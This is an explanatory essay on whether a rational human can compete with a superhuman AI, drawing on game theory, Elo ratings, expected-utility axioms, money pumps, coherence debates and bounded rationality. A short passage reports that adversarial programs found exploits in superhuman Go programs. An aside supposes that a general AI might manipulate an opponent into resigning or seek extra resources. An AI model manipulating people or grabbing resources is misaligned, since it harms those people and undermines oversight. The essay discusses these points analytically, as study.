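# Can a Rational Human Compete with a Superhuman AI?

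## What the question asks

Whether a rational human can compete with a superhuman AI is a question in decision theory and game theory. Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure of the results, and game theory is the study of choices whose results also depend on what others choose. A superhuman AI is one that does a stated task better than the best human. Chess has had such systems for about two decades. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and a program on an ordinary desktop machine beat the then champion Vladimir Kramnik in 2006, in the last major match on even terms.

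Suppose one program plays both chess and noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) as well as any machine can. No living person can win an even chess match against it, but a careful child can draw every game of noughts and crosses. The child needs only a short list of rules, like the one Allen Newell and Herbert Simon used in a 1972 program. The child completes a line if possible, and otherwise blocks the opponent's line if necessary. If neither rule applies, the child makes a fork (two open threats at once) or stops the opponent from making one. Failing that, the child takes the centre if it is free, then a corner, then a side. If the program opens in a corner, for instance, the child has to take the centre, because any other reply lets the program force a win. A player who follows these rules cannot lose, even to the most powerful computer anyone could build. The game has only 765 essentially different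 positions, and greater intelligence cannot improve on the best moves already known for them.

The guarantee assumes that the opponent can only make moves on the board. If the opponent could also talk the child into resigning, the game would be much larger, and the guarantee would not cover it.

In principle, chess is the same kind of thing. Ernst Zermelo proved the first formal theorem of game theory in a 1913 article on chess. Its usual modern version is that either White can force a win, or Black can, or both can force a draw. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, point out that Zermelo cared more about how many moves a forced win takes, and that László Kalmár gave the clear general statement some fifteen years later. The proof now common in textbooks, which is not Zermelo's, works backwards from finished positions, each of which is a win for White,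 a win for Black or a draw. A position one move earlier is a win for the player to move if at least one move leads to a winning position for that player, a loss if every move leads to a win for the opponent, and a draw otherwise. Because the game is finite, repeating this step eventually gives a result for the starting position. Amir and Evstigneev (2017), in *On Zermelo's theorem*, extend the theorem to every two-player game with finitely many stages, alternating moves and complete information. In any such game, either one side has a winning strategy or both have unbeatable ones.

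Most players expect perfect chess to end in a draw, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, there is a way to play that even a superhuman AI could not beat, and people lose because they cannot find it. Connect Four, by contrast, has been solved. The side that moves first can always win, so a person who had memorized the winning strategy and moved first would beat any opponent.

This difference can be called headroom, the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best performance possible. Noughts and crosses has no headroom, while chess has a good deal. More complex tasks don't always have more headroom. The atmosphere is far more complicated than a chessboard, but a vastly better reasoner betting on whether it will rain in a given town a year from today would hardly beat someone who looked up the average for the date. Small measurement errors grow over time until they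 overwhelm the forecast. The same reasoner might do a lot better if the bet were on rain the day after tomorrow. So whether a rational human can compete with a superhuman AI depends on the game as well as on the players.

### The vocabulary of games

Zermelo and his immediate successors wanted to know who can force a win and how quickly. Schwalbe and Walker credit John von Neumann with asking, in a 1928 paper, how a player should behave to get a good result when the other player is trying to do the same. Most of the terms that follow are used to address that question.

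A *player* is any person or machine whose choices affect the outcome. A *strategy* is a plan that specifies what the player will do in every situation that could arise, including those that never do. The rule list for noughts and crosses is a strategy, whereas "open in the corner" is only a move. A *payoff* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player, such as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

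With those payoffs, chess and noughts and crosses are *zero-sum games*, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, so the two sides have nothing to negotiate about. In a *general-sum game*, both players can gain or both can lose. Suppose a seller would accept anything above £60 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to £100. Each secretly writes down a price, and if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, the bicycle is sold at the seller's price. A sale at £70 leaves the seller £10 better off and the buyer £30 better off, but if there is no sale, neither gains anything.

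A *best response* is the strategy that does best against a given strategy of the opponent. If the buyer writes £70, the seller's best response is also £70, since a higher figure would lose the sale and a lower one would bring in less money. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others. Both writing £70 is an equilibrium. Both writing £90 is too, and it is much better for the seller, but the definition gives no basis for choosing between them. Two children who both follow the rule list are also in equilibrium, because neither can do better than a draw by changing only their own plan. Real players may not reach an equilibrium, since that takes both correct beliefs about the other side and good replies to those beliefs, and people often lack both.

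### Four ways to be a competitor

People who disagree about whether humans can compete with a stronger machine often have different contests in mind. "Competitor" has at least four relevant meanings, and a person can be a competitor in one sense but not another.

The most familiar is winning a fair share of even contests. The evidence for it is match results, and the usual way to condense them is the Elo rating, a score for playing strength from which one can compute the expected result between two players. A win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. If the weaker player's rating is D points below the stronger player's, the weaker player's

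expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)).

Equal ratings give an expected score of one half. A gap of 400 points gives the weaker player 1/11, or about 9%, and a gap of 800 gives 1/101, or about 1%. Every further 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten, so the weaker player's expected score shrinks quickly but never reaches zero. The formula does not separate wins from draws. An expected score of 1% over a hundred games could mean one win or two draws, and two draws are more likely in top-level chess.

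Ratings compare players only within the pool where they were earned, and comparisons between people and engines often ignore this. Magnus Carlsen led the list of the international chess federation, FIDE, in May 2026 with 2840, according to Chess.com's *Sindarov Rises To No. 5, Erdogmus Becomes Youngest-Ever 2700* (2026). The engine Stockfish 18 was rated 4103 in February on a list from CCRL (2026), a group that tests chess programs against one another. Taken at face value, the difference of 1,263 points gives Carlsen an expected score below a tenth of one per cent. But the engines on CCRL's list played each other, at high speed and from shuffled starting positions, and never played the people on FIDE's list. The difference is therefore not a reliable measure of how much stronger Stockfish is, though nobody doubts that it would win.

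A single rating predicts chess results well because those results are mostly transitive: if A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a parable about a small-town chess player named Mr Humman, makes this point in a good reply to the common complaint that no single number can capture a player's style. The rating need not correspond to anything inside a player's head. Mr Humman gives himself a 40% chance against an International Master. By the rating formula, a 40% chance against a master rated 2400 would take a rating of about 2330, and his is far lower.

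"Mostly" allows for exceptions, which matter for another kind of competitor, the player whom the opponent cannot exploit. The child at noughts and crosses never beats the program but never loses to it either. Showing that a player is this secure requires a proof that its strategy holds up against every opponent or, failing that, a determined search for an opponent who can break it. A long record of wins isn't enough, and neither is a high Elo rating, which measures average performance, because ordinary opponents may never find the weak spot. Strong programs for the board game Go are the best-known case. Researchers trained adversarial programs to beat them, and people then won with the same tactics. The adversaries were themselves poor players, and Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, said the team had beaten them "fairly easily". David Wu, who first developed the Go program KataGo, told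 Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

A weaker player may also be able to win with a resource advantage. Go players give the weaker side extra stones, and chess players remove a piece from the stronger side. The smallest handicap that evens the score then measures the difference in skill. The essay *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* uses handicaps to argue that DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero is superhuman only in symmetric contests. It rates AlphaZero at about 3500 and values a pawn at about 200 points, so that playing without a queen would bring the program down to roughly 1500, far below a grandmaster at 2500. This estimate is too simple, because it assumes that losing the ninth pawn's worth of material lowers the rating as much as losing the first, and it mixes ratings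 from different pools. Actual handicap games are much better evidence. Outside board games, the resource might be money, time, information or physical control of equipment, and it is harder to measure how much of it would make up for a given difference in skill.

Finally, the weaker side may hold something that the stronger side must bargain for. This has no counterpart in chess, because it needs a general-sum game. The relevant evidence is what the weaker side controls, what it is worth to the stronger side, and how easily the stronger side could make it, take it or do without. Economists' law of comparative advantage, that a country more productive at everything can still gain by trading with a less productive one, does not guarantee that a particular trade will be worthwhile. Mr Humman cites the law to argue that the master who has just crushed him should take him on as a partner. *The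 Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* answers that the gains from trade must outweigh the time and resources it takes, and that explaining a chess problem to Humman would take the master longer than solving it. This is a fair point, but it leaves open how often the gains would be too small. Chess is about the least favourable case one could choose, because the weaker player has only worse moves to offer.

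### Who plays, and at what

"A human" is ambiguous too. It can mean one person without help, which is the version the famous chess matches tested and the hardest one for the human side.

One person with AI tools is a different competitor from an unaided human. In advanced chess, which Kasparov introduced, each player consults an engine and then decides on the move, so it is hard to say who is competing. If the person and the engine together score no better than the engine alone, the person has added nothing to the play. The pair should therefore be compared with the engine alone, because comparing the pair with an unaided human mostly measures the engine. A partner with different strengths helps only if there is a reasonably quick way to tell whose judgement to trust on a given move.

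"Human" could also mean organised humanity, that is, many people with institutions, equipment and a division of labour. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* imagines all the world's grandmasters conferring and sending AlphaZero one move a day. Its author would bet their life savings that the program wins a hundred games before the humans win one. Nobody has run the experiment, but the bet seems sound. It tells us less about organisation in general, because choosing a single chess move is hard to divide among many people, unlike building a power station. An organised group can also change the rules or decline to play, which no chess player can do during a game.

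The term "superhuman AI" needs the same care, because a system may be superhuman at one task and unremarkable at a similar one. Even within chess, it matters whether the task is winning games or judging positions. Stockfish beats every human over a game, yet it misjudges certain blocked positions, known as fortresses, in which one side has extra pieces but can't use them. A human sees a draw where the engine's evaluation still shows the side with extra pieces clearly winning. *TTT-Bench* (Mishra, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests for a similar gap by giving step-by-step reasoning models four simple games in the style of noughts and crosses. The models' success at olympiad mathematics had left it unclear how they would cope with games that people find effortless.

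An AI system is *generally superhuman* if it does nearly all tasks better than the best human. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* discusses superintelligent AI in this sense, "whose intelligence far exceeds our own across the board". Nearly all the evidence from matches comes from systems that are superhuman at one game. A generally superhuman system might also pick a more favourable game, talk its opponent out of a winning position or look for more resources, which these systems cannot do. Evidence from chess and Go therefore applies only partly to generally superhuman AI, and how far it applies is disputed.

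The question can't be answered until "rational" is defined. Under the strictest standard, no human chess player is rational. *Complex Decisions and Performance Under Cognitively Bounded Rationality* (2022) studies chess because human cognitive limits rule out fully rational decisions there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes a range of looser standards, and a grandmaster who loses a game can fall short of one standard while fully meeting another.

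## The ideal rational agent and why no person is one

The strictest standard of rationality, which no chess player meets, is that of the *ideal rational agent*. Such an agent has coherent preferences and beliefs, always picks the option with the highest expected utility, and can think for as long as it likes at no cost. *Expected utility* is the average value of an option's outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If an option has n possible outcomes, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ and utilities u₁ to uₙ, then

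expected utility = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ.

The agent prefers a 30% chance of 100 units of utility, with nothing otherwise, to a certain 25 units, because the gamble has an expected utility of 30.

Nobody carries a table of utilities around, so the numbers have to come from somewhere. John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived them from preferences in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They considered lotteries, meaning options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. If an agent's preferences between lotteries obey a few conditions, or axioms, then there is a set of utilities such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The modern version has four axioms:

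- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a p chance of X to a p chance of Y when the rest of the lottery is the same in both cases.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

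We can then assign utilities by setting the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble with a p chance of the best outcome and a 1 − p chance of the worst. For example, if the best outcome is a world cruise and the worst is a week at home, someone who would give up a week at the seaside only for a 70% or better chance of the cruise gives the seaside a utility of 0.7.

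Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as known. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage derived the probabilities from preferences too. A person who would rather win £10 if it rains tomorrow than £10 if it stays dry evidently thinks rain more likely than not. With enough preferences of this kind, and a longer list of axioms, Savage could recover a full set of probabilities and a set of utilities. Both theorems show only that the agent's choices fit the formula, not that anyone does these sums in their head.

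People's choices often don't fit expected utility theory. The economist Maurice Allais gave the best-known example in 1953, which involves two choices. The first is between £1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of £1 million, a 10% chance of £5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of £1 million and a 10% chance of £5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of £5 million in the second. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first preference implies that 0.11 × u(£1m) is greater than 0.10 × u(£5m), and the second implies the reverse. No utilities can satisfy both, and the pair of choices violates the theory's independence axiom.

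### Paying to go in circles

Many people who see Allais's sums are unmoved and keep their answers, so there has to be some further reason to obey the axioms. The usual reason is that breaking them costs you something by your own lights. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and currently holds A. A trader offers C in exchange for A and £1, and the person accepts. The trader then offers B for C and another £1, and finally A for B and another £1. The person now holds A again and is £3 poorer. This is a *money pump*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, works through a version with pizza toppings in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). The argument relies on several premises:

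- The person thinks each swap worth £1.
- The person considers each offer on its own, ignoring the offers that will follow.
- The person's preferences stay the same throughout.
- The trader knows those preferences and is in a position to make the offers.
- The person would rather have kept A and the £3.

The assumption that the person ignores later offers is the easiest to attack. Suppose the person knows all three offers in advance, and a refusal ends the trading. Accepting the second offer would leave them holding B, and they would then accept the last offer and end up with A. They foresee this while holding C, which they prefer to A, so they refuse the second offer. The person therefore pays £1 once, to swap A for C, and is content with that trade.

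Foresight does not protect the person from every pump, however. The person might face three choices in a row. First, they can take A minus £1 and leave, or go on. Next, they can take B and leave, or go on. Last, they choose between A and C. Working backwards, they would pick C at the end, so they would take B at the middle step, because they prefer B to C. The first choice is therefore between A minus £1 and B, and they take A minus £1. They foresaw every step and still lost a pound they could have kept by going on twice and then picking A. The only way out is to make a plan at the start and stick to it, even when the last step goes against a current preference. Philosophers have long disputed whether a rational agent can do that.

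Fixed preferences are a more reasonable assumption over a few minutes than over a few years. Someone who sells a flat, misses it and buys it back at a loss may have learned something about city life. A person can also notice the first £3 loss and change their mind, in which case the money pump works only once.

Few shopkeepers know their customers' preferences well enough to run a money pump, though a superhuman AI might. But circular preferences can do harm even without an opponent. In an example Yudkowsky borrows from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of time in taxis. Even someone with muddled preferences can use the crude defence of refusing every deal a trader offers. Perfectly consistent preferences also don't provide skill in other contests, so a person who has them can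 still lose every game of chess.

### Is there a theorem behind it?

Writers on AI risk have often used the money pump to argue that sufficiently advanced AI systems will not throw away things they want, and so will behave as if they maximize expected utility. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem supports this inference. Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor Savage's mentions exploitation. Other results do concern sure losses, but they either constrain only the agent's beliefs or assume that its preferences are complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they depend on premises that could be false. Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) offers a pump for each of the four axioms, but Thornley points out that those for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness.

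Thornley therefore challenges completeness. Take someone who has to choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album and prefers neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. But it may well not, in which case they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which completeness forbids. They can still be pumped if they swap the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg minus a dollar, since neither swap goes against their preferences. But they can refuse the second swap by adopting a rule never to choose anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Thornley argues that this rule blocks every pump for completeness. The rule never requires an agent to act against a preference, provided its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices. Such an agent avoids these pumps even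 though no set of utilities represents its preferences. Adam Bales also concludes, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), that the simple argument from avoiding exploitation to expected utility fails.

One reply is that Thornley uses "coherence theorem" more narrowly than other people do. In Yudkowsky's looser usage, any result counts if it shows that an agent which avoids some kind of self-defeating behaviour must look coherent in some respect. This is a fair point about terminology, but it doesn't supply the missing argument for completeness. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the weaker claim that coherence arguments imply a push towards goal-directed behaviour. That seems right. An agent, or whoever trains it, has a reason to remove inconsistencies that make the agent lose things it wants, but no such reason to remove a preferential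 gap that causes no loss.

johnswentworth (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, does offer a proof, for a deliberately small setting in which every action has one certain result and the agent's values concern the state of the world at some final time. Some restriction of this sort is necessary. If agents may also value the swaps themselves, then the person who paid £3 to get A back might simply enjoy swapping, and no behaviour whatever would count as incoherent.

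### Limits that care cannot remove

A careful person could find and remove the cycles in their preferences, but the requirements on belief are much harder to meet. Yudkowsky imagines someone who gives a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails. That person would pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 on heads and 70p for one worth £1 on tails, spending £1.30 to get £1 back. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Those probabilities are easy to correct, but the laws of probability also require certainty about every logical truth, and at least as much confidence in a conclusion as in the premises that imply it.

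An ideal rational agent would know everything that follows logically from what it knows, a requirement philosophers call *logical omniscience*. Anyone who has learned the rules of chess has all the premises needed to settle whether White can force a win. An ideal rational agent would therefore know the answer, but no person does. A bookmaker who had worked it out could sell a bet that was certain to lose to someone who doubted the answer. The bookmaker would only need to have calculated more than the customer, and would not need inconsistent odds. A superhuman AI could have the same advantage over a person on a great many questions.

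Even writing down the ideal agent's beliefs is impossible. A full set of probabilities for 300 yes-or-no questions includes one for every combination of answers. There are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Computer scientists have measured how hard ideal play would be. Ordinary chess is a single finite problem, so they study chess on an n-by-n board with more pieces and ask how the work grows with n. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding whether a given side can force a win from a given position is EXPTIME-complete, and J. M. Robson proved the same for Go under Japanese rules in 1983. EXPTIME is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows at most exponentially with the size of the problem, and a complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class. No method can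 keep the growth for such problems down to a fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube. Faster machines therefore help little. If every extra row on the board multiplied the work by ten, a computer a thousand times faster could handle three more rows in the same time.

These results do not show that the 8-by-8 game is impossible to solve, and they do not rule out excellent but imperfect play.

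Finding an equilibrium is hard in a different way. It is like walking through a huge building in which every room has at most one door in and at most one door out, and all the doors open one way. You start in a room that has only an exit. If you keep walking, you must reach a dead end, because returning to an earlier room would require a second door into it. But you may have to pass through an astronomical number of rooms first. PPAD is the class of problems with this structure, where a solution is sure to exist but may be hard to find. Building on work by Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou, Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved in 2006 that finding an equilibrium of a two-player general-sum game is PPAD-complete, even if the players may randomize. Most experts believe no fast method exists, though nobody has proved it. Two-player zero-sum games are easier, thanks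 to von Neumann's minimax theorem, but only if the table of payoffs is small enough to write down, which it isn't for chess.

In some games, even unlimited time would not be enough to find a best response. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (Dargaj and Simonsen, 2020) studies two players who repeat the same game forever and care only about their long-run average payoff. In many such games, a computer program can play a strategy that has a best response, but no program can compute one. Roughly, the program treats the other player's moves as answers to questions about whether certain other programs ever finish running, and what they output. It keeps checking these answers in the background and punishes any that it finds to be wrong. A best response would have to get every answer right, and Alan Turing's work on the halting problem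 shows that no program can always do this.

Earlier researchers had shown this for particular games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. Dargaj and Simonsen found that it holds exactly when the game allows a player to earn more than they could if the other side always made its most damaging move. Rock-paper-scissors fails this condition because every move has a reply that beats it. An opponent can run a copy of a program that plays the game, see its next move and play the winning reply.

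The result rules out a machine that could find the best reply to every program it might face, even though no real contest lasts forever and nobody is likely to meet such a contrived opponent.

### Whether a superhuman AI would be coherent

All of these limits apply to any computer, so a superhuman AI cannot be an ideal rational agent either. The survey *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) draws the same conclusion from the halting problem and from Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. But an AI could still be much closer to the ideal than any person. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) expects this of systems that can improve themselves. He argues that they will clarify their goals, represent them as utility functions and try to act as economic theory recommends. Yudkowsky makes a more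 modest claim. He accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but suggests that a powerful machine would still look coherent to people because they would not be able to see its remaining mistakes.

The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed instead that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He called this the "hot mess" theory and tested it with a small survey of scientists he knew. Four people listed 60 entities, made up of machine-learning models, animals and other organisms, well-known humans, and institutions. Five ranked the entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by how well a single consistent set of goals explained their behaviour. Among living creatures, institutions and models, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

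This evidence is thin. The raters agreed fairly well about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein himself suggests that clever behaviour may look incoherent to people who don't understand it. He also grants that a less coherent agent could still be more effective. If its abilities grow tenfold while the share that serves a consistent purpose halves, it becomes five times as effective.

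In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how consistent AI models' errors are instead of relying on opinions. They gave models each question at least 30 times and split the errors into bias, which repeats from one attempt to the next, and variance, which changes. They call the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for a model that always gives the same wrong answer and 1 for a model whose errors show no consistent direction. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in the first half of 2025, on tasks that included science questions, general knowledge and repairs to real software.

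The clearest finding is that more of the models' error came from variance on questions where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. These questions also tended to be harder, so Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question as well. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions and slightly less consistent on the hardest, though the team describes the second trend as noisy. Averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers, up to the 32 they tried, but didn't change bias. An agent acting in the world often can't do this, because it gets only one attempt.

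The critique *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the measure has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense, since a model that almost never errs can score close to 1 if its rare errors are random. In the formula for the software tasks, a single test that the model passes with probability p has a total error of 1 − p and a variance of p(1 − p), so the error-incoherence is p. A model that passes nine times out of ten therefore scores 0.9, and one that passes once in ten scores 0.1. In a reply that appears to come from the research team, the writer agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the claims about superintelligence went too far. The objection doesn't undermine the finding about length, because the longer and shorter attempts were similarly accurate. That finding shows that long chains of work are less repeatable, but not whether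 the models' preferences are circular.

Other researchers have tested preferences directly, and their results are less favourable to the hot mess theory. Yiting Chen and colleagues, in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), had a GPT model divide budgets between options at varying prices, in decisions about risk, time, other people and food. They checked whether any set of utilities could explain all of its choices. The model was more consistent than people who did the same tasks, although its consistency depended on how the researchers worded the choices. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), asked a range of models to choose between pairs of outcomes, and found that circular preferences became rarer as the models became more capable. But as Thornley's egg and album example shows, when a model has to pick one of two outcomes, its answer can't reveal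 whether it has a preference, is indifferent or has a gap in its preferences. These experiments therefore support transitivity better than completeness, and neither tested a generally superhuman system.

For a human opponent, whether an AI system's mistakes are systematic (bias) or random (variance) may matter more than how coherent the system is. A person can learn to exploit a mistake repeatedly if the system makes it every time, as people did against strong Go programs. An occasional random mistake helps only a player who recognizes it at once and is good enough to take advantage of it.

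### An unreachable norm

If neither people nor machines can meet the standard, why should anyone be judged by it? Many philosophers hold that "ought" implies "can". On that view, a grandmaster who doesn't know whether White can force a win hasn't broken any rule of rationality, since nobody could have known.

Defenders of expected utility reply that a standard can be useful for judging decisions even when it would be unfair to blame anyone for missing it. Perfect play, for example, is the right test of a chess move even if neither player could have found the best one. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi distinguish the theory as a description of how people choose from the theory as an account of how they should choose. Experiments like Allais's don't refute the second, however many there are, because they only show how people choose.

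This defence works well for comparing results, but it is less convincing as advice, because a step towards the ideal can leave a limited agent worse off. The person who gave heads 60% and tails 70% is certain to lose 30p to the bookmaker. If that person fixes the inconsistency by settling on 90% for heads and 10% for tails, the beliefs obey the laws of probability. But the person will now pay 90p for a heads ticket worth 50p on average, and so loses 40p on average.

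Savage recognized a related difficulty in 1967. To comply fully with his theory, someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to calculate the digit, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. A sensible person would guess instead, but the theory cannot justify guessing because it assumes that thinking uses no resources. For the same reason, it doesn't help anyone decide when to stop thinking.

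## Standards of rationality for agents with limits

A club chess player has three minutes left for the rest of a game, and the opponent has just left a pawn where the player's queen can take it. With an hour, the player could work out whether the pawn is free or a trap, but every second spent on this move leaves less time for the twenty or so remaining.

Savage's theory can't help this player, because it assumes that thinking takes no time or effort. Simon took up this problem in 1955, aiming to replace the all-knowing agent of economics with one whose behaviour fits the information and computing power that real organisms have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also introduced the term *bounded rationality*, which now covers any account of good decision-making by agents with limited time, memory or information.

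Simon's best-known proposal is *satisficing*. The agent sets a standard, called its aspiration level, and takes the first option that meets it rather than searching for the best one. The player might ask only for a move that keeps the king safe and loses no material in the next two moves. If capturing the pawn meets this standard, the player captures it without finding out whether another move was better. In Simon's account, the aspiration level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, so a player who has found no acceptable move after thirty seconds will settle for less.

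Satisficing gives the player a rule for when to stop looking, but not for deciding how good a move must initially be to be accepted, or which moves to look at first.

### The best program instead of the best move

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian point out that people can calculate the best aspiration level for certain problems, but that Simon's approach leaves the rest of the agent's design fixed. They compare four standards that AI researchers could aim for instead.

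A *perfectly rational* agent is the same as the ideal rational agent, and it would play the right move immediately. A *calculatively rational* agent eventually reaches the choice that was best when it began to think. A chess program that searches every line to the end of the game is calculatively rational, but it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. With three minutes left, it would lose on time before it finished analysing the pawn.

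A *metalevel rational* agent also chooses what to think about. For each decision, it carries out whichever calculations lead to the best move it can find in the time available. In 1971, the statistician I. J. Good described something similar as maximizing expected utility after allowing for the time and effort spent deliberating. This standard seems to suit the player but is hard to meet, because choosing the right calculations is itself a calculation, and often a harder one than choosing the move.

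*Bounded optimality* avoids that regress by judging the program that produces the moves, and not each move or each stretch of thinking. Let M be a machine, L(M) the set of programs it can run, and E its environment, which includes the opponents and the clock. If V(l, M, E) is the average utility that results when M runs program l in E, then

best program = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l in L(M),

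where "argmax" stands for the program that makes V largest.

Russell and Subramanian's example is a personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory that plays tournament games against grandmasters. Its memory holds about 67 million ones and zeros, so it has about 2 to the power of 67 million possible programs. Because that number is finite, at least one program must have the best average score, which makes it boundedly optimal. Every machine has such a program, even if nobody knows how to find it, whereas no machine can be perfectly rational at chess. Russell and Subramanian could construct boundedly optimal programs only in much simpler cases, such as a machine that has to read the address on a letter and send it to the right bin before the next letter arrives.

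For a person, the machine is the brain and the program is everything they have learned to do with it, including habits, memorized openings and rules for using the clock. The player with three minutes left can't change much of this during the game.

### When another minute pays

The best program is easiest to work out when time has a steady price, as it does for someone who keeps a taxi waiting. Suppose an agent has several methods of deciding. Method i takes time tᵢ and leads to a choice of average quality qᵢ, and each unit of time costs c. Russell and Subramanian prove that the best program then runs only one method, the one with the highest value of

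qᵢ − c × tᵢ.

A chess player's time becomes more valuable as it runs out, but the same comparison works if we use the actual loss from each extra minute. Suppose the player's instinct is to leave the pawn alone, which gives an expected score of 0.50. A minute's thought has a 30% chance of finding a better move, worth 0.70, and so raises the average to 0.56. It also leaves less time for later moves, which lowers the expected score by 0.04. A second minute adds little and leaves the player seriously short of time.

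| Time spent on this move | Expected score, ignoring the clock | Cost in later moves | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few seconds | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| One minute | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| Two minutes | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

So the player should think for one minute and then move. The minute is worth spending only because the analysis might change the player's mind about leaving the pawn alone. The net benefit is so small that spending another half-minute calculating how long to think would cancel it. A sensible player therefore decides before the game how long to think, perhaps with a rule never to spend more than a minute on a move once the clock is down to three minutes.

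Russell and Subramanian show what an agent can do when the deadline is unknown. It can run the best method for a one-second deadline, then the best methods for two seconds, four, eight and so on. When the deadline comes, it gives its best answer so far. On a machine four times as fast, this does at least as well as the best program for any particular deadline. The extra speed makes up for the time spent on the shorter methods and for the chance that the deadline interrupts a longer one.

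The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply the same idea to the human mind in *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020). Their standard, *resource rationality*, says that the best mental strategy is the one with the highest value of

expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and effort.

The comparison covers only strategies that a human brain can carry out. Lieder and Griffiths use the comparison to explain behaviour as well as to judge it. For example, people who estimate a number by adjusting an initial guess usually stop too soon, which may be a reasonable tradeoff if each further adjustment takes effort and improves the estimate less than the one before.

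### When a simple rule is more accurate

In the chess example, quick decisions save time but lose some accuracy. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that a simple rule can be both quicker and more accurate. In his account of *ecological rationality*, a rule is rational if it suits the environment where someone uses it, whether or not it obeys the axioms of expected utility theory. Simon had compared the mind and its environment to the two blades of a pair of scissors, which have to fit each other to cut.

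One of Gigerenzer's rules is "take the best". To judge which of two cities is bigger, a person might start with the most reliable clue they know, such as whether each city has a top-division football team. If only one city has a team, they choose that one and ignore the other clues. If not, they go on to the next clue. When data are scarce, this rule has often predicted better than statistical methods that weigh all the clues together.

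The best-known comparison of this kind concerns investment. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared a rule that splits money equally between assets with 14 models that try to find the best split from past returns. None of the models consistently beat the equal split on seven sets of real data. With 25 assets, an optimiser has to estimate 25 average returns, 25 variances and 300 covariances, which describe how each pair of assets moves together. DeMiguel and his co-authors calculated that, for returns like those on US shares, the optimiser would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat the equal split with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. Investors typically use five or ten years of data.

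In the terms used earlier for AI errors, the equal split has bias but no variance. It ignores real differences between assets, but an asset's lucky decade has no effect on it. The result depends on the optimiser's estimates, however. Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington replied in *In Defense of Optimization* (2010) that the models did badly because they estimated future returns from short stretches of the past, and that optimisers with cruder but more stable estimates usually do better than an equal split. The result also doesn't count against the ideal rational agent, which would know how unreliable its estimates were and could split the money equally itself.

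### When the opponent shapes the environment

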